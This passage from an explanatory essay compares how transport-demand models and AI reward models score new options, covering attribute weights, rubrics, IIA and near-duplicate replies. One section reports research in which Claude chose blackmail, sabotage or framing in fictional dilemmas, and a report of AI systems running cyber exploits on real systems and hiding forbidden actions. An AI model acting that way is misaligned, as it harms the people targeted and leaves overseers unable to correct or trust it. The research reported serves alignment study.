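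Some networks do not settle on a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies networks in the limit of infinite width, where a trained network's average prediction is that of a Gaussian process whose kernel is determined by the network's design. For a broad class of simple networks, the kernel grows with the size of the input, and the paper proves that some training sets then lead to unbounded outputs. Adding a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, keeps the output bounded. In small experiments, networks without this step continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while networks with it soon levelled off.

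These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since blurring a photograph does not make its pixel values grow indefinitely. Language models normally contain many normalisation steps, so a reward model built on one is unlikely to give extremely high scores, though a bounded score can still be badly wrong.

### Where resemblance misleads

Two options can look alike but differ in value. Kang and colleagues found an apparent example in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. When they added speckled noise, its estimates went up instead of drifting to a constant. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A reward model could similarly overrate a false reply that has the confident tone and neat headings of good ones. Searching for high scores makes this more likely. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool a classifier,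 its predictions moved further from the constant, even though the images were less like the training data.

One difference between two options can also matter more than any number of similarities. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that keeping left in New York may resemble keeping right in London, since both put a driver on the wrong side of the road. A measure that compared only the acts would treat keeping left in New York as similar to keeping left in London, so years of safe driving in London would count in favour of a choice that could cause a head-on collision. Comparing acts together with their circumstances solves this problem, but only because we already know which circumstance matters. The kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$ gives two replies a similarity of 0.61 if they differ by 1 on a single attribute, whether that attribute is the correctness of a dose or the number of commas. A modeller can stretch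 the scale for correctness so that small differences count for more, but learning how far to stretch it requires feedback on replies that differ in correctness and little else.

A new option may be better than every familiar one, but a weighted average can never exceed the highest familiar score, so no reply in the running example can score more than 3. A Gaussian process can predict scores slightly above the familiar ones close to the data, but far from the data it gives an excellent reply and nonsense the same score, the prior mean. An uncertainty bonus like the one in the tile game would help. With a prior mean of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, E would overtake C if the bonus were more than one standard deviation. But the players saw a tile's true value as soon as they clicked on it, and a bad tile wasted only one click, whereas a best-of-N program that picks a strange reply may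 never get feedback on whether it was good.

### When resemblance is the safer choice

The same ceiling is useful when a wrong high score would do serious harm. One of the weightings that fit the feedback on A, B and C was (2, −1), which gives E a score of 19. A program that used it would choose E over any familiar reply, based on an untested assumption. E would score at most as high as C with a weighted average, and lower than C with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is 2.

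How much protection this gives depends on the default. A prior mean equal to the average familiar score is too generous if most strange replies are bad, since gibberish would then be rated as average. The distance measure must also reflect the differences people care about, or a bad reply can score well by resembling a good one. Judging by resemblance works best when a new option has familiar ones close by on all sides, so that the default has little effect on its score.

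It also matters how much is lost by passing over a good option. A hospital that screens automated replies to patients loses little by rejecting a brilliant but odd reply when a good ordinary one is available, but a laboratory that uses a model to pick out promising ideas for new drugs could lose the ideas it was looking for.

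## Judging a new option by its attributes

Judging a new option by its attributes can place it far above every familiar one, which judging it by resemblance to familiar options cannot do. If raters have valued every improvement in accuracy so far, a reply more accurate than any they have seen should score higher than all of them. The modeller needs to know only the new reply's attributes and how much each one matters, so no familiar reply has to resemble it.

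The economist Kelvin Lancaster built a theory of demand on this idea. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966, reprinted 1976), he assumed that people's preferences are about the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves, and that each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions. LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* gives the example of a shopper who buys orange juice for its vitamin C, its potassium and its sweet, tart taste. When a new juice comes on the market, she already has preferences about most of its characteristics.

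Also in 1966, the economists Richard Quandt and William Baumol applied similar reasoning to transport. They described each way of travel only by attributes such as speed and cost, rather than as a train, bus or plane. A forecaster could then treat an unbuilt railway as one more combination of speed and cost. Quandt and Baumol's *Studies in Travel Demand. Volume II* includes tests of this "abstract mode" model and a study of demand for passenger trains in the Northeast Corridor of the United States.

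### From attributes to a score

To forecast demand for the railway in the commuters' city, the planners first list the attributes that matter. Suppose they settle on travel time and cost. Next they estimate a weight for each attribute from past choices, which gave the car a score of 2, the bus 1 and the bicycle 0:

| | Minutes | Dollars | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Bus | 40 | 2 | 1 |
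| Bicycle | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The car is 20 minutes faster than the bus and costs 4 dollars more, and its score is 1 higher. The bus is 15 minutes faster than the bicycle and costs 2 dollars more, and its score is also 1 higher. If each minute saved adds $a$ to the score and each dollar spent takes away $b$, then

$$20a - 4b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15a - 2b = 1$$

so $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.25. With real data, the planners would have many trips with different times and fares. They would look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, much as a developer does when training a reward model.

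The planners then describe the railway in the same terms. Suppose it will take 35 minutes and cost 4 dollars. Compared with the bus, it saves 5 minutes, which adds 0.5, and costs 2 dollars more, which subtracts 0.5. Its score is therefore 1, the same as the bus's.

The weights are also easy to check for plausibility. Dividing 0.1 by 0.25 shows that these commuters would pay $0.40 to save a minute, or $24 an hour. If that were several times what most of them earn, the planners would know something was wrong.

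### Attributes that always moved together

The planners could solve for both weights because time and cost did not change in step. In the feedback on replies A, B and C, accuracy and length did, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. If accuracy has weight $w$ and length has weight $1 - w$, the scores of the two new replies are

$$D = 3w + (1 - w) = 1 + 2w \qquad\text{and}\qquad E = 10w + (1 - w) = 1 + 9w$$

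Reply E, with accuracy 10 and length 1, scores 10 if only accuracy matters, 1 if only length matters and 5.5 if they matter equally. An error of 0.1 in the weight changes D's score by 0.2 and E's by 0.9. A small error in the weights matters more the further a new option departs from the pattern in the feedback.

Feedback on D would help estimate $w$. Suppose raters compare C with D 100 times and choose C 62 times. By the Bradley-Terry formula, C's lead is then about 0.49, which makes $w$ about 0.76. But 100 comparisons leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true figure were 57%, $w$ would be 0.86, and if it were 67%, $w$ would be 0.65. Over that range of $w$, D's score would stay between 2.3 and 2.7, but E's could vary from 6.8 to 8.7.

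Such a wide range may not affect the decision. E beats C, the best familiar reply, whenever $w$ is above 0.22, so a best-of-N program could pick E without knowing its score precisely. E also beats D for any rater who values accuracy even slightly, since the two are equally short. Before collecting more feedback, a modeller can check whether any weights that fit the data would change the choice.

### An attribute left off the list

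The planners assumed that only time and cost matter. But suppose commuters also like the privacy of a car, and that this adds 0.5 to the car's score. The first equation becomes $20a - 4b + 0.5 = 1$. The second stays the same if the bus and the bicycle offer no such advantage. Each minute saved now adds 0.15 to a score, and each dollar spent subtracts 0.625. These weights fit the old scores as well as the first set, but they reduce the railway's score from 1 to 0.5.

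The planners left privacy off their list of attributes and saw commuters pay 4 dollars extra to drive. They concluded that commuters did not mind spending money, but part of those 4 dollars bought privacy. The railway also costs more than the bus but offers no privacy, so the planners overrated it. Leaving an attribute off the list can distort the weights of the others, even when the new option lacks that attribute.

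The new option may also have something important that the list omits. The commuter who eventually took the train, for example, liked being able to read on it. Choice modellers often give each familiar option its own constant, like the 0.5 for the car, to account for whatever the listed attributes miss. But they have no past choices from which to estimate a constant for a new option, such as San Francisco's BART railway before it opened.

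The obvious answer is to list more attributes, and some omissions are easy to spot in hindsight. Rugg (1972), in *The Demand for Abstract Transport Modes*, adapted Lancaster's theory to travel and included the time and money it takes to switch between modes, which most earlier work on travel demand had overlooked. A commuter whose train journey takes 35 minutes in the timetable may also have to drive to the station, park and wait on the platform. But each added attribute needs a weight, and the more attributes there are, the more likely it is that some of them varied together in the past.

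### Beyond the range of the feedback

Even with a complete list and the right weights, the score may be wrong for an option with much more of an attribute than people have experienced. Raters have never seen a reply with an accuracy above 3. Perhaps any accuracy beyond 4 doesn't matter to them because they cannot tell the difference. Scoring on that assumption, with $w$ at 0.76, leaves the scores of A, B, C and D unchanged but lowers E's from 7.8 to 3.3.

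E still narrowly beats C, but a program that searches for high scores would keep looking for replies with an accuracy of 20 or 50. If its measure of accuracy were slightly wrong, it would increasingly select for the errors in that measure while raters gained nothing.

Adding up also assumes that a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another. In the planners' model, a low enough fare compensates for a journey of any length. Rugg's model includes limits on time, distance and money, and no strength in another attribute can make up for exceeding a limit. A commuter who has only an hour to get to work cannot use a free train that takes 90 minutes. If every journey in the data took less than an hour, her past choices would not reveal the limit.

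### Named attributes for judging replies

Reward models can use an explicit list of attributes too. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, level of detail and repetitiveness. They had a language model score each reply on every attribute, and rescaled the scores so that the average training reply got 0 on each. They then fitted one weight per attribute to the preference data, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

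One of their examples is the question of what a person can create with the programming language Java. One reply explained that people use Java to create applications that run on a computer, and the other just said "Robots". In the version that used GPT-3.5 to give the marks, three attributes had the largest weights:

| Attribute | Lead of the longer reply | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
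| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.99 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 2.26 | 0.187 | 0.42 |

The longer reply scores 0.83 higher on these three attributes combined, so on these alone raters should prefer it 70% of the time. Readability made no difference because both replies got the same mark for it. A person can inspect a judgment like this and disagree with part of it.

The method is also more stable because it has so few weights to estimate. Go and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, used one model in each pair to pick the best of up to 256 replies, and compared the two models' scores for that reply. The scores diverged for ordinary reward models as the number of replies grew but stayed close for attribute-based ones, for which about 500 comparisons were enough.

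Another language model, Claude 2, then compared the reply each reward model ranked best out of 16 with a reply picked at random. On a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the choices of the attribute-based model that used GPT-3.5 won 81% of the time. Those of a version that used the smaller Flan-T5-XL won 74%, and those of an ordinary reward model built on the same Flan-T5-XL won 59%. The attribute-based models had a smaller advantage on a second dataset, where the win rates were 67%, 58% and 56%, and the difference between the last two was within the margin of error. No human raters took part in this comparison.

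The results favour named attributes when data are scarce. But stability is weak evidence that the scores are right, because two models that use the same list of attributes also share its omissions. If none of the 13 attributes captures what is wrong with a strange new reply, both models will overrate it and agree with each other. Some attributes are also very broad. "Helpfulness" is close to being the whole preference, so the language model that scores the attributes still has to make much of the overall judgement.

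The marks can be wrong too. In another example, a reply about the *Mona Lisa* names the wrong painter and dates the picture to the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave it 0.28 for factuality, above the average for training replies. Current models would be much less likely to make that mistake, and Go and colleagues found that larger language models gave more useful marks. Still, a correct weight for factuality does not help if the program cannot recognise falsehoods about a subject that is new to it.

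### Rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used rubrics as rewards for tasks whose answers a program cannot simply check. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written for one prompt, with points for each. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the fraction of the available points the reply earns.

The main difference from Go and colleagues' method is that the writer of the rubric sets the weights instead of inferring them from past choices. This avoids the problem of separating attributes that always varied together in those choices. If the writer gives 10 points for accuracy and none for length, E's advantage over C doesn't depend on which of the two attributes past raters cared about. However, the weights can be wrong if the writer misunderstands what people want.

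Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child. A rubric gives 10 points for the correct dose, 5 for explaining when to see a doctor and 3 for plain language. A reply that gives a dangerous dose but meets the other two criteria earns 8 of the 18 points. A plainly worded reply that tells the parent to ask a pharmacist earns only 3, so a program that maximises this score will choose the dangerous reply.

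The writer can fix this by deducting 10 points for a dangerous dose or by rejecting the reply outright, but both fixes require the writer to foresee the danger. An unfamiliar reply can have a fault or merit that no criterion mentions and that therefore doesn't affect its score.

People also find rubrics surprisingly hard to apply. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched the intended order of quality far less closely when they used a rubric than when they compared pairs. A language model may apply a rubric more consistently than a busy lawyer, but splitting a judgement into parts does not by itself make it more accurate.

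### Attributes that nobody named

In the standard reward model design, the language model represents a reply as a long list of numbers, and the final linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. These numbers play the same role as the attributes in the planners' calculation, but training determined what they represent, and they have no names.

The alternative design described earlier, which Razin and colleagues compared with this one, derives the score from probabilities. A reply's score depends on how much more likely the trained language model is to write it than the starting model was:

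$$\text{score} = \beta \ln \frac{\text{probability under the trained model}}{\text{probability under the starting model}}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. Razin and colleagues set out to explain why this design does worse on familiar content in unfamiliar wording.

Their analysis follows what a single training comparison does to the score of some other reply. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the internal representations stay fixed and only the final weights change. In the standard design, the change in the other reply's score is then proportional to

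$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each $h$ is a reply's internal representation. The new reply's score goes up if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen reply's than with the rejected one's. Its exact words make no difference except through the representation. Since language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, a paraphrase of a good reply benefits along with the original.

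In the probability-based design, the change also depends on which words the replies share. In the simplest case, every reply is a single word, and training on a comparison between "yes" and "no" changes only the output weights for those two words. The weights for "certainly" and "never" don't change, so those two replies have equal scores both before and after training. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the accuracy on unseen words stays at exactly 50%, however good the internal representations are.

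With longer replies, the effect can be worse than no learning at all, because raising the score of a good reply can lower the score of its paraphrase. Words that fit the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so making one wording more likely can make another wording of the same thought less likely.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both designs ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the standard design was still right every time, but the probability-based design was right only about 2% of the time, which means it had almost completely reversed the preference.

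Their larger experiments used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training data | Test replies | Standard design | Probability-based design |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
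| Mathematics | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in other wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows the predicted weakness most clearly. In the last row, neither design did much better than guessing on chat and code after training on mathematics. Representing the meaning of a reply helps only if the weights learned on one subject are also right for another, and here they evidently were not. The theory does not explain why the probability-based design did better in the third row, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

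They ruled out another explanation for the gap, that the probability-based design has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The probability-based design recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test comparisons, slightly more than the standard design, even though its language model could not produce any.

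### Training on reasons as well as cases

A rater's choice between two replies does not show which attribute decided it, but the rater's stated reason can. If raters who preferred C to B had added "because it's more accurate", a modeller would have grounds to prefer the weights (1, 0) to (0, 1), even though both fit the choices. So a model trained on reasons might generalize to new situations more reliably than one trained on choices alone.

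Some of the best evidence comes from training a language model's own behaviour rather than training a reward model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the training examples with their ordinary reward model worked even less well. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in this unfamiliar setting.

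Next, the researchers had the AI generate new answers to such dilemmas, with instructions encouraging it to think about its ethical obligations, and deleted the instructions before training. In the new answers, the AI still resisted every time but more often explained why. After training on them, the rate fell to about 3%. The result was similar when all the datasets were the same size, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

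In the most efficient training data, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations produced a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, which matched the best result from training on dilemmas like those in the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved behaviour on a broader assessment, where training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour.

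The content of the advice was crucial. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the answers still discussed ethical dilemmas, but the rate rose to 19%, not much better than with no extra training.

The reasons may have taught the model which attributes of an action matter, or they may have changed how it behaves by default in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They suspect that in situations its safety training did not cover, a model falls back on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. On this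 account, the new material improved that default, much as changing the labels of unfamiliar examples changed a reward model's default score. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It also notes that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell whether a model that gives good reasons is acting on them. Similarly, a human rater who says they chose an answer "because it's more accurate" may have been swayed by its length.

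## The red bus/blue bus problem in choice models and in reward models

Even a perfect score for a new option does not tell a forecaster which other options it will take choices from. The logit model settles that question through independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which keeps the ratio of any two options' shares fixed. Every share has the same sum in its denominator, so dividing one share by another cancels the sum:

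$$\frac{\text{share of } i}{\text{share of } j} = e^{s_i - s_j}$$

A new option adds a term to the sum but doesn't change this ratio. This makes forecasting easy, because planners can calculate every new share once they know the new option's score. But the forecast doesn't depend on how closely the new option resembles an existing one.

### From two Beethovens to two buses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this property in his book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection in a review a year later. He imagined a listener who, given a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony, picks the Debussy three times out of five. He then added a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, which the listener likes exactly as much as the first. Under IIA, the three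 shares must be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so the Debussy drops from 60% of choices to 43%. Adding another version of the same symphony would therefore make a listener who usually chose Debussy usually choose Beethoven.

McFadden applied the objection to transport in the 1970s, and it is now called the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal scores. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Nobody cares about the colour, so the blue bus has the same score, and the logit model gives each of the three options a share of 1/3. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to a bus that differs from the existing one only in colour. In reality, half the commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

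The logit model makes this mistake because it assumes that the random parts of the options' values are independent. Each morning, the car's value has to exceed two separately drawn values, one for each bus, so the car ranks first a third of the time. But whatever makes the red bus more or less attractive on a particular morning, such as rain or a heavy bag, affects the blue bus in the same way. The two buses therefore share one draw, and the car's value exceeds theirs half the time.

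Planners who know that two buses are identical can count them as one option. Deciding how to count options is harder when they are only partly alike, such as an ordinary bus and an express that skips half the stops.

### Grouping similar options

The nested logit model allows for partial similarity. The modeller puts similar options into a group, called a nest, and a number $m$ between 0 and 1 describes how distinct they are. The nest then competes with everything outside it as if it were a single option with the score

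$$s_{\text{nest}} = m \ln \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nest}} e^{s_j/m}$$

Inside the nest, the options divide its share by the usual logit formula, but with every score divided by $m$.

If the car and both buses have a score of 0, the buses' nest has a score of $m \ln 2$, and the buses' combined share is

$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{e^{m \ln 2}}{1 + e^{m \ln 2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-m}}$$

When $m$ is 1, the buses are unrelated and together get two thirds of the trips, as in the plain logit model. As $m$ falls towards 0, the buses become nearly identical and their combined share approaches a half. At $m = 0.5$, where the random parts of the two buses' values have a correlation of 0.75, the buses together get 0.586 of the trips and the car gets 0.414.

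The value of $m$ also affects which options passengers switch to when one gets worse. Suppose a fare increase lowers the red bus's score by 0.5. The plain logit model predicts that half the passengers it loses will switch to the blue bus and half to the car. With $m$ at 0.5, the predicted share switching to the blue bus is 68%. Planners can therefore estimate $m$ from how passengers responded to past fare changes.

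Dividing the scores by $m$ makes small differences matter more within a nest. If the blue bus scores 0.1 higher than the red bus, it gets 52% of bus passengers when $m$ is 1 but 73% when $m$ is 0.1. This is realistic, since most people will take the slightly cheaper of two otherwise identical buses.

For a new option, though, the modeller has to choose a nest without having seen anyone choose it. In the commuters' city, the car had a score of 2, the bus 1 and the bicycle 0, and the planners gave the new railway a 1. Here are the forecasts if they leave the railway on its own, nest it with the bus or nest it with the car, with $m$ at 0.5 in both nests:

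| | Car | Bus | Railway | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the railway opens | 67% | 24% | – | 9% |
| Plain logit | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Railway nested with the bus | 60% | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Railway nested with the car | 60% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

All three models fit the earlier choices equally well, because a nest with only one option in it behaves like that option on its own. They also give the railway the same score, but their forecasts of its share range from 8% to 20%. The bus company loses a third of its passengers in one forecast and hardly any in another. A forecast can therefore be wrong even when every score is right, which is why the economist Kenneth Train later tested whether IIA had distorted the forecast for San Francisco's BART railway.

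### Letting tastes differ

The mixed logit model, now a standard tool for estimating demand, does not need nests. It works out which options compete from their attributes and from differences between people. Each person follows the logit formula with their own weights, and an option's overall share is the average over everyone:

$$\text{share of } i = \int \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

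Here $x_i$ lists the attributes of option $i$, $\beta$ lists one person's weights, and $f(\beta)$ describes how common each set of weights is.

Suppose the only attribute is whether a vehicle is a bus. Half the commuters dislike buses and give this attribute a weight of −3, and the other half like them and give it a weight of 3. When there is only a red bus, 95% of the first group and 5% of the second drive, or 50% overall. After an identical blue bus arrives, 91% of the first group and 2% of the second drive, or 47% overall. Most of the blue bus's passengers are people who like buses and used to take the red one.

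The car still loses three percentage points, because IIA holds for each person even though it no longer holds for the population. If one commuter is indifferent and drives on half of all mornings, the model predicts that the blue bus will cut this to a third, which is the full original error. To avoid this, the modeller has to let that person's weights also vary from morning to morning.

Where the railway's passengers come from depends on which tastes vary most among commuters. If commuters differ mainly in how much they value privacy, the railway will take passengers mostly from the bus, since neither offers any. If they differ mainly in how much they mind a slow journey, it will compete with whatever takes about as long. Past choices contain some evidence about which tastes vary most, but only for attributes on the modeller's list. Two options that are close substitutes because of an attribute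 missing from the list will look unrelated.

### Finding similar options with surveys, text and pictures

Listed attributes can also make options look more alike than they are. Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2022), in *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, note that the 2020 Toyota Camry, a family saloon, and the 2020 MINI Clubman are very similar in power, fuel efficiency, passenger space and weight, but doubt that buyers see them as similar.

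So they asked people directly which products were alike. In an online survey, students and paid workers looked at one breakfast cereal at a time and picked the two most similar to it from a set of eight. Each answer yields 12 comparisons, because each of the two chosen cereals is judged more similar to the first than each of the six others. They used 107,820 such comparisons to place 86 cereals in a six-dimensional space so that the distances fitted the answers as well as possible. Such a set of positions is called an embedding.

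Magnolfi and colleagues then used supermarket sales to estimate how a cereal's price affects its rivals. When they measured distance by sugar, fibre and fat, a 1% price rise for Cocoa Krispies increased sales of Cocoa Pebbles by 0.069%, and a 1% rise for Honey Nut Cheerios increased them by almost as much, 0.065%. With distances from the survey, the figures were 0.106% and 0.045%, which is much more plausible for two chocolate cereals and one honey one. But the researchers had no independent measure of the true effects, and the survey distances hardly improved the fit to total sales. In a mixed logit model, the embedding and the listed attributes gave similar results. The survey's main advantage may be that it works for products such as clothes or music, whose important attributes are hard to list.

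In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) tested how well models predict substitution between books. More than 9,000 people chose one of ten books, and then chose again from the remaining nine. The second choice shows which book a person switches to when their first choice is unavailable. The models learned only from the first choices and then predicted the second ones.

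To measure similarity, the researchers used pretrained neural networks to turn each book's cover, title, description and reviews into embeddings. They compressed these into a few numbers per book and treated the numbers as attributes in a mixed logit model. All the versions predicted second choices better than plain logit:

| Source of the attributes | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
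| Covers | 7.0% |
| Listed attributes, such as year and length | 11.7% |
| Descriptions | 17% |
| Reviews | 23% |

When one of the ten, a self-help book called *Dopamine Detox*, was unavailable, 60% of the people who had chosen it switched to one of the other two self-help books. Plain logit predicted 25%, because it reassigns people according to each book's overall popularity. The model that used listed attributes predicted 36%, and the one that used reviews predicted 44%, so even the best model underestimated how strongly similar books compete. The review model also failed to identify the most common second choice among people who had picked one fantasy novel. That was another book from the same series, which 27.5% of them chose, but the model predicted only 10% and ranked three mysteries and another fantasy novel above it.

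The experiment is limited evidence about new options. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers removed a book instead of adding one. A book that nobody has read also has no reviews, so a publisher would have to rely on the description. Compiani and colleagues also warn that their method is less suitable for predicting what happens when a product's design changes, because it relies on a correlation between the embeddings and people's choices, and a change to a book could alter its embedding without affecting those choices.

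Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, show in simulations that if an embedding measures similarity badly, the estimation effectively discards it and the predictions revert to those of plain logit. A modeller who adopts mixed logit to escape IIA can therefore end up close to it anyway. They propose adjusting the model's predictions using its remaining errors on the choices it was fitted to. On the book data, this correction raised the success rate at identifying a book's closest substitute from 40% to 70%, although the test covered only ten books.

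### When IIA distorts the scores themselves

A transport planner starts with scores and calculates shares. Training a reward model goes in the opposite direction, from raters' choices to scores, so a wrong assumption about shares can produce wrong scores. These errors can affect even best-of-N programs, which only need to know which reply is best.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements. In their word-based version of the bus example, a program guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. Adding "feline" as a third reply should not reduce the share for "dog", but a logit model with equal scores gives each word a third. Such cases are common in language because people can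 rephrase almost any reply without changing its meaning.

Now suppose that 60% of raters like one kind of reply and 40% like another, and that they don't care which reply of their favourite kind they get. Each rater chooses from three replies, two of the popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split their choices between the two popular replies, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model can match these shares only by giving the less-liked kind a score that is higher by

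$$\ln \frac{0.4}{0.3} = \ln \frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

If the raters had compared one reply of each kind, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the popular kind would have scored higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

Training a language model on the scores can make even a lead of 0.29 decisive. The ideal solution to the usual training objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the language model initially writes the popular kind of reply 80% of the time, it will write the less-liked kind 99% of the time after training.

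Xu and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting with plenty of data, this reversal happens whenever the popular kind makes up a larger share of the replies than of the choices, counting only sets that contain both kinds. If each set has four replies and the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the popular kind makes up 66% of the replies in those sets but gets only 60% of the choices, so the reversal happens. The error is therefore more likely when the language model already tends to write what most people want. When each set is a pair, those that contain both kinds have one of each, so the reversal doesn't happen as long as more than half of the raters prefer the popular kind. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for the most common version of the probability-based design.

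They also tested the effect on a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. All the training data concerned one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. When each training query had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

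The simulated raters liked informative answers just as much in both cases. But with three informative answers, each got only about 23% of the choices, so the brief answer looked best with 30%. This shows that a reward model of realistic design can make the error that the arithmetic predicts, though a test with one question and simulated raters cannot show how often this happens in practice.

### How far pairs solve the problem

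Xu and colleagues say the fault is not pronounced in the most common approach, in which developers fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then optimise it. They warn mainly about departures from that approach, such as asking raters to choose from longer lists.

Longer lists don't cause this problem if raters rank every reply. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that developers often convert rankings into pairs. In the example with three replies, everyone who likes the popular kind ranks both popular replies above the third, so each popular reply wins the correct 60% of its comparisons with the third.

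Converting a single choice into pairs does not help in this example. Suppose the program records only that the chosen reply beat the other two. A given popular reply then beats the less-liked one 30% of the time and loses to it 40% of the time. In the remaining 30%, the rater chose the other popular reply, so the program records no comparison between the given reply and the less-liked one. The ratio is again 3 to 4, so the less-liked kind still leads by $\ln(4/3)$. A product that suggests several replies and learns from the one the user picks could have this problem even if its developers train only on pairs.

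Some training methods go wrong even when raters compare just two replies. Inclusive learning, for example, is meant to make a language model express each idea in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. It uses the probability of a reply as the reply's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. To match the raters' choices, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. The total weights are then 10 × 1.5 = 15 and 100, so the language model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long replies, because they can be worded in more ways than short ones.

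Near-duplicates can also affect an ordinary reward model trained on pairs. If raters disagree, there may be no set of scores that matches the result of every pair, and the best compromise depends on which replies the raters compared. Halpern and colleagues explain that when the model can give each reply any score, this compromise ranks replies by their average win rate against the replies in the data, which is closely related to a voting method called the Borda count. If the data contain many versions of one reply, comparisons with that reply count many times.

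Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show how this can change the top reply. They use the same pattern of tastes in a proof and in a small experiment about descriptions of Paris:

| Raters | Like most | Like somewhat | Like least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

With the strengths of preference in their proof, a description about romance beats one about art 64% of the time, art beats food 64% of the time, and food beats romance 55% of the time. The average win rates, counting a comparison of a description with itself as 50%, are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. If we add a second description about food, exactly as good as the first, art rises to 0.53 and romance falls to 0.51, so art takes first place. This happens even though nobody's preferences have changed,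 because art does well against food and is now compared with two food descriptions instead of one.

### Reward learning that allows for near-duplicates

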